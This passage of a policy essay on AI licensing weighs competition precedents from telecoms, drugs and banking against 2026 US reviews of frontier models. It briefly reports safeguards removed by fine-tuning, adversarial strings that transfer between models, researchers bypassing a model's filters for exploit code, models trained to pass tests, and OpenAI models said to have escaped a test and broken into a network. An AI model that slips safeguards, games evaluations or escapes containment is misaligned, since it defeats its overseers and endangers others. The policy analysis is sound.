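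Canada barred newcomers from selling the reserved frequencies to incumbents for five years. In 2013 it refused to let Telus, one of the three national operators, buy Mobilicity, a struggling newcomer. Mobilicity sought protection from its creditors a few months later and was still in difficulty in 2015, when the government let Rogers, another of the three, buy it. Shaw, a cable company, never used its reserved licences to build a mobile network and sold them to Rogers. Shaw instead bought Wind in 2016 and later agreed to be bought by Rogers. To get that deal approved, the companies sold Wind, by then called Freedom Mobile, to Vidéotron in 2023.

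Free Mobile had the largest effect on its market. It paid €240 million for its licence, compared with €619 million for each of the earlier ones, but received only about a third as much of the main 3G spectrum. It launched with an unlimited plan at €19.99 a month and rented access to Orange's network while it built its own. Marc Bourreau, Yutec Sun and Frank Verboven concluded in a 2021 study that Free Mobile's arrival pushed the three incumbents to launch cheap brands they had held back.

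Vidéotron, Free and Three all belonged to companies with an established business elsewhere, while NextWave and Mobilicity were start-ups. These few cases can't prove much, but a reserved licence seems to work best for a company that can afford several years of losses. In AI, that might mean a large company from another industry rather than a new laboratory.

### When an incumbent buys the newcomer

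An incumbent can also have a reason to buy a rival product and shelve it. Suppose its existing drug earns $100 million a year, and a start-up could finish a competing one for $30 million. The new drug would earn the start-up $60 million a year and reduce the incumbent's earnings to $50 million. If the incumbent owned both drugs, they might earn $120 million together. Finishing the new drug would therefore add $60 million a year to the start-up's earnings but only $20 million to the incumbent's, so only the start-up would recover the $30 million cost within a single year.

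*Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, looks for this pattern in data on more than 16,000 drug projects. After an acquisition, projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue if they overlapped with the buyer's own drugs than if they didn't. The paper estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were meant to eliminate a future competitor. Such deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities. But an acquisition can also help a project, because a large company can often finish a drug that a start-up can't afford to test.

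Large companies have often hired an AI start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had been building frontier models, and paid it a reported $650 million. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI in a reported $2.7 billion deal, and the start-up then relied more on other companies' models. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, for a reported $20 billion.

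These deals don't prove that the buyers wanted to remove a competitor. Inflection's founders may have doubted that they could raise enough money to keep up. Britain's competition authority decided that the Microsoft deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Still, each deal left one fewer independent company that might have reached the frontier.

### Whether licence transfers should need approval

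American law requires the FCC's consent before a broadcaster or mobile operator transfers its licence, and the NRC's before a reactor licence changes hands. Both rules also cover a sale of the company that holds the licence. Safety alone makes the same rule necessary in an AI law, because a buyer could replace the managers and security measures that the regulator had examined.

Blocking a sale to protect competition is harder to justify, because investors in a start-up often count on selling it. Suppose a new developer has a 10 percent chance of being worth $5 billion on its own and a 30 percent chance of selling to an incumbent for $500 million. Its expected value is $650 million. A ban on all sales would cut that by 23 percent, to $500 million. If the law barred only sales to other licensed developers, and an outsider would pay $400 million, the expected value would be $620 million, less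 than 5 percent below the original figure.

A reasonable rule would let outsiders buy a licensed developer once they had passed the safety examination. An incumbent would also have to show that the newcomer it wanted to buy could not survive or find another buyer. The regulator should decide within a few weeks, since Mobilicity got weaker while it waited. The rule should also cover deals like Inflection's, in which a company pays for a model and hires the team that built it. Individual researchers must be free to change jobs, but the regulator could review the payment, and should re-examine the start-up's licence if its safety staff have left.

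### Reusing safety evidence in AI

Regulators can infer from a drug's chemistry that a copy will act like the original. Nothing comparable exists for AI, since two models with the same score on a general test can differ in what they know about pathogens or in how easily someone can get past their safeguards. Even a slight change to a model can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

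An entrant therefore couldn't use an incumbent's test results to show that its separately trained model is safe, but it could reuse other things.

| Evidence | What an entrant could reuse | What it would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A test for a dangerous ability | The design, the scoring and the pass mark | Its own model's results |
| A security audit of a rented data centre | The owner's approved audit | That it controls its own staff's access |
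| Results for an open-weight model it builds on | The original results, as a starting point | New results for the gravest dangers and anything its changes could affect |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests | The design | That the filter works on its own model |

Suppose the $20 million cost of the licence in the earlier example consists of $8 million to design tests, $4 million to audit a data centre and $8 million to run the tests. An entrant that could reuse the test designs and the audit would pay $8 million plus any fee for reusing them. For a developer with a budget of $100 million, the cost before that fee would fall from 20 percent of the budget to 8 percent.

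Section 505(b)(2) of American drug law is a closer precedent for letting entrants use incumbents' work than the ordinary generic route. It lets a company rely on published studies for part of its application and run its own studies for the rest. For AI, the regulator would have to decide which differences between two models need new tests, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Many American medical devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which may itself have been cleared the same way. DePuy's ASR metal hip entered that way, and the company recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced its chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Small changes could also add up in AI licensing. If each new version of a model could be 5 percent more capable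 than the last without a full examination, the tenth would be 55 percent more capable than the first. The regulator should compare every version with the last one it examined in full.

Developers have begun to share some of this work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an arrangement for exchanging safety information, but Felstead lists only six members, all large companies. A newcomer outside the group would have to discover for itself what the members have already shared with one another.

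Antitrust law may discourage wider sharing. Courts usually weigh the benefits of cooperation between competitors against the harm, but they condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically. Felstead thinks they could treat an agreement to pause development the same way, even if its purpose was safety, but that developers would not violate antitrust law if another law required the pause. A licensing law could likewise require developers to give safety evidence to the regulator, which would pass it on. The companies would then have less reason to meet privately, where they might also discuss prices or release dates.

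### Keeping some of the evidence secret

Publishing a safeguard in full lets attackers practise on a copy until they find a way past it. If developers share a safeguard, a method that defeats it for one company may defeat it for all. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that got past the safeguards of open models, and many of the same strings worked on closed ones. Publishing tests also lets a developer train its model to pass them without making it any safer.

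Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't find flaws in a filter they have never seen, and a company may keep a weak one secret to avoid embarrassment. Good encryption stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, but AI safeguards have not reached that standard.

Generic drugs offer a partial answer, because a company can rely on the FDA's decision without seeing the evidence behind it. An AI regulator could run a secret test on the entrant's model and report only the result, with enough detail for the entrant to fix a fault. It could also confirm that a data centre had passed its audit without revealing how it is secured. Sharing a filter is harder because the entrant needs the filter itself. The regulator could share it under a confidentiality agreement with developers that had passed a security examination.

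### Who pays for shared evidence

If newcomers could use every test for free, developers might wait for someone else to design the next one. Congress dealt with a similar problem in drugs by giving the original company five years of exclusivity. That would be too long for an AI test, since the leading models would have changed several times by then. An incumbent also needs less of a reward than a drug company, because it must test its own models anyway to get a licence.

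American pesticide law uses another method. A company that submits safety data for a new pesticide can have exclusive use of that data for ten years. Later applicants can then rely on the data if they offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator sets the price if the companies can't agree. An AI law could shorten the exclusive period to three months, or drop it and require only payment.

Suppose a developer spends $12 million on a test for cyberattack skills. The second company to use the test would pay the developer $6 million. A third would pay $2 million to each of them, so that all three would have paid $4 million each. A start-up might still struggle to find that much, so the shares could depend on revenue, with a small minimum. Evidence of a new danger should be free to every developer immediately, because a delay could put people with no connection to these companies at risk.

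The 180-day reward for challengers could also be useful here. An incumbent has little reason to show that an expensive requirement is unnecessary if the expense keeps rivals out. The regulator could offer a faster review to the first newcomer to find a cheaper test, then let everyone use it. It would first have to try the new test on models with known dangerous abilities, since a test can be cheap because it misses things.

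### Public computing and reserved licences for AI

Governments could also provide computing power to entrants. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one training run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole machine for about seven months. A public machine of this size would be more useful for safety tests, which need far less computing power, so several small developers could share it.

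Companies that rely on government computing need it to stay available if they are to remain in business, much as new local phone companies depended on lasting rules for renting incumbents' networks. A start-up that planned its tests around free chips could be unable to finish them after a budget cut. The government should therefore commit the chips for a whole licensing cycle and allocate them without favoring any company.

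A reserved licence would help only if the government capped the number of licences, since otherwise a newcomer could apply for an ordinary one. If a law allowed only five developers, it could reserve one place for a company that held no licence and shared no owner with a licence holder. The regulator should give that place to the applicant that does best in the safety examination and charge a fixed fee, to avoid repeating the C-block auction. The winner should not be able to sell the licence to one of the other four for several years, and should lose it if it doesn't start training by a set date.

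A cap on training compute would need a similar reserve. Suppose a country limited all frontier training to 10^28 operations a year and divided the total according to each company's use the year before. A new developer would get nothing, however good its safety record. Reserving a tenth for newcomers would give them 10^27 operations, enough for ten training runs of 10^26. If the leading developers were using 10^27 operations per model, the reserve would be enough for only one training run of that size.

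## Who grants and renews the licence

A two-year approval or a provisional licence can work very differently depending on who decides the applications. If officials can refuse without giving reasons, a new developer can't tell what to fix, however generous the entry rules are. If developers choose and pay their own examiners, renewal may become a formality. The United States faced the problem of unexplained decisions in 2026, when federal officials began to control some model releases before Congress had passed a law on the subject.

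### How the government reviewed models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. White House officials argued for weeks about how to respond. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, which the White House scrapped in May.

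Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

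The order disclaims licensing only narrowly. Its section on frontier models may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, but agencies keep every power they already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from two versions of a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality,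 so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The concern became clearer later. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same. Officials still had reason to worry, because Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic itself rated above all but the most skilled human security experts. A small gap in the safeguards might have led to a larger one. It is less clear why officials couldn't explain this to the company in the letter.

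Anthropic and the government negotiated for 18 days. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and computing power for tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

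The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch and attributes it to security concerns. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the default. After more government tests, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

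A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." Legally, the official was probably right, because no published rule prohibited the release. But the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market, which made a government request hard for OpenAI to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

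### Rules that only some developers have seen

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline and went through it with a few large companies, but did not publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

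The hacking tests must stay secret to be useful, but officials can publish the deadlines, the name of the deciding office and the way to challenge a decision. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity accepted that officials might withhold parts of the framework but asked them to release its standards and procedures. The groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

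On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord isn't legally binding, but if customers come to treat it as a mark of approval, other companies will need to know how to join.

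### Effects on customers, rivals and small developers

Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 18 days, though they could still use the company's older models. Most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while the roughly 20 companies in the preview could already use it against their competitors.

The effect on rival developers is less certain. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. They feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable overnight. The share price reflects what investors expected, and customers may have acted differently. The senators also accepted that the dangers could be real, and pointed out that in July OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's network.

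Nobody has yet documented a small developer that the government refused or delayed, so the harm to small developers remains a prediction. Nolan reports one argument that leaving open-weight models out of the framework means fewer obstacles for companies trying to catch up, and another that it may push customers towards closed models that look government-approved.

There is better evidence that going through one review gives a company an advantage in the next. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes Altman's guess that the next review would be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. Carpenter found a similar advantage for familiar companies in drug approval. A newcomer can't make up for its inexperience by reading the rules if officials keep them private.

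The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The group accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't compare two decisions if they know neither the criteria nor the reasons.

### Banks that can choose their regulator

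A government could protect entrants from a single hostile or slow official by letting them choose between licensors. In the United States, a new bank can apply to a state or to the OCC, and can switch later. However, a bank can use this freedom to look for the most lenient regulator.

Leniency is hard to measure because risky banks may choose lenient regulators, whose banks would then look worse for reasons unrelated to supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014), avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. The examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. More banks failed in states whose examiners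 were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were soft because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy seemed to explain more of the difference, and a shortage of resources explained some of it. An AI regulator in a state that depended on one large developer might be lenient for the same reasons, without any corruption.

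The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, had an additional reason to be lenient. It was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid at least a tenth of its budget. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office from its previous federal regulators. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, another large savings bank under the office's supervision, failed the next year. One of the office's senior officials had let IndyMac backdate new capital so that it looked healthier than it was. Savings banks specialised in mortgages, so some would have failed in the housing crash under any regulator, but the crash does not explain the backdating. Congress abolished the office in 2010, and the OCC took over most of its work the following year.

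### Verifiers that developers choose

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let each of the largest AI developers choose its own government-licensed verification organisation. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a verifier's licence must submit a plan describing its tests and how it will keep them up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary for AI Security must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

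The bill sets no end date for a verifier's licence, though regulations could add one. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence on certain findings, some of which concern misconduct, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence. A verifier must also lose its licence if models it verified prove too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete.

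Obsolete methods are a suitable ground for revoking an AI verifier's licence because the Under Secretary wouldn't have to prove misconduct or wait for the licence to expire. But somebody would have to notice that the methods were obsolete and defend that finding against a verifier whose business was at stake. With a two-year licence, the verifier would have to show at renewal that its methods still worked. Congress could use both rules, so that an honest verifier with outdated tests couldn't renew its licence routinely or keep it for two years after the tests stopped working.

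Officials may still hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if there are only two or three verifiers. The bill gives a developer no set period to replace a verifier that loses its licence, although going without one can cost up to $1 million a day. New developers could also struggle to find a verifier. The duty to hire one begins a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence, but a company that reaches the top tier later has only 90 days, even if every verifier is busy. The bill requires a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' capacity and the barriers to becoming a verifier, which should reveal a shortage.

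An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to stop verifiers from pleasing their clients. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the standard. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors in that group were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

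The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one, somewhat like repeat measurements of pollution. But the developer would still choose its verifier, a choice that random assignment would remove. Rechecking might settle fewer disputes about AI than about pollution, because the danger of a new model is much harder to measure.

Some competition between verifiers would be useful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several government-authorised certifiers that would try out different standards, methods and costs. Developers who opted in would be protected from some lawsuits. A small developer might benefit if a certifier found a cheaper way to test. The government could keep certifiers from competing on leniency by running its own secret tests on a sample of the models they had passed, much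 as federal examiners' ratings exposed lenient state ratings.

### What happens when the regulator is late

Deadlines protect entrants from running out of money while they wait, but they may also lead to rushed decisions. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the FDA agrees to meet deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before each deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

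Suppose that 2 percent of drugs approved at other times are later withdrawn. An odds ratio of 5.5 then implies that about 10 percent of those approved just before the deadline are withdrawn. The estimate was very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which in this example means a withdrawal rate between just under 3 percent and about 36 percent.

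FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern remained. Even if it did, the deadline may not have caused all of it, because difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to be decided near the deadline. The safest conclusion for AI is that a regulator with deadlines needs enough staff to meet them. It should also be able to extend a review once if it publishes a specific unanswered question.

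A law must also settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline anyway.

| Result of a missed deadline | First-time applicant | Company seeking renewal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application fails | Cannot start | Must stop | Officials can refuse by doing nothing |
| Any existing permission continues | Cannot start | Keeps operating | Delay protects incumbents |
| Approval is automatic | Can start | Keeps operating | A dangerous model may get through |
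| Limited approval if an outside tester has passed the model | Can start with a few customers | Keeps approved models in service | The tester may be too lenient |

Incumbents can also use automatic approval, which looks like the best protection for an entrant. In 2004 Verizon asked the FCC to exempt its business broadband services from many telephone rules. By law, such a request succeeds unless the FCC denies it in time. The four commissioners couldn't agree, and Verizon won in March 2006 without a written decision. When competitors sued, a court ruled that it had no agency decision to review.

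Full automatic approval would also allow a frontier model to be licensed without passing the safety test if there were too few examiners. The limited version in the last row is safer, provided the tester has finished the tests for catastrophic dangers and the developer keeps the weights private. Full automatic approval could be reasonable for small matters, such as a change of office address or a minor update that doesn't affect a model's abilities.

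### Reasons, appeals and the burden of proof

When a regulator publishes the reasons for a decision, other companies can learn from them. If it explains that it refused to license a model because testers stole the weights through a contractor's account, the next applicant can check its own contractors. Reading past decisions gives a newcomer some of the experience that OpenAI gained from its own review. The regulator can leave out details that would help an attacker.

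Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would satisfy the Commerce Secretary. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. Courts could review a final order but generally not the provisional one that precedes it.

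A developer that used all of that time would wait 40 days for a decision, more than twice as long as Anthropic took to negotiate its way back. It could get a faster answer by fixing the fault and asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the order, since the Secretary would have to reply within 14 days. A large company with staff in Washington might still prefer to negotiate, but the formal procedure matters more to a company that can't get a meeting with the Secretary.

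The bill would also make unauthorised restrictions on these grounds unenforceable and let developers challenge them in court. That might have helped Anthropic in June. It would help less with requests like the one to OpenAI, because a company that agrees to a limit is unlikely to sue over it. Requiring officials to publish such requests within a few days would at least let other developers see what the government asked for.

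These rights apply to restrictions on a model, but an entrant also needs a way to challenge the refusal of its first licence. The model could be obsolete before an ordinary lawsuit ends. A small technical panel outside the regulator could instead hear the appeal within 30 days, with the power to order a new test. The panel shouldn't approve a dangerous model just because officials made a procedural mistake.

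The burden of proof could shift during the application. The developer would first have to show that it meets the published requirements and passes the secret tests. After that, the regulator could refuse the application only by identifying a specific danger and giving evidence for it, so officials couldn't turn down an unfamiliar company out of vague unease. This rule would be risky when a model had a completely new ability, because there might be little evidence of danger yet. The regulator should therefore be able to pause such a release briefly while it runs more tests.

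Appeals can also help incumbents keep newcomers out. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that an existing radio station could challenge a licence for a new competitor, even though lost business was not in itself a reason to refuse the licence. An AI law could let competitors submit safety evidence without letting them delay an approval by suing. Their evidence may well be valuable. Amazon, whose researchers found the way past Fable's safeguards, is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models. A regulator should take such a report seriously, repeat the test and show the developer the result before restricting the model, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
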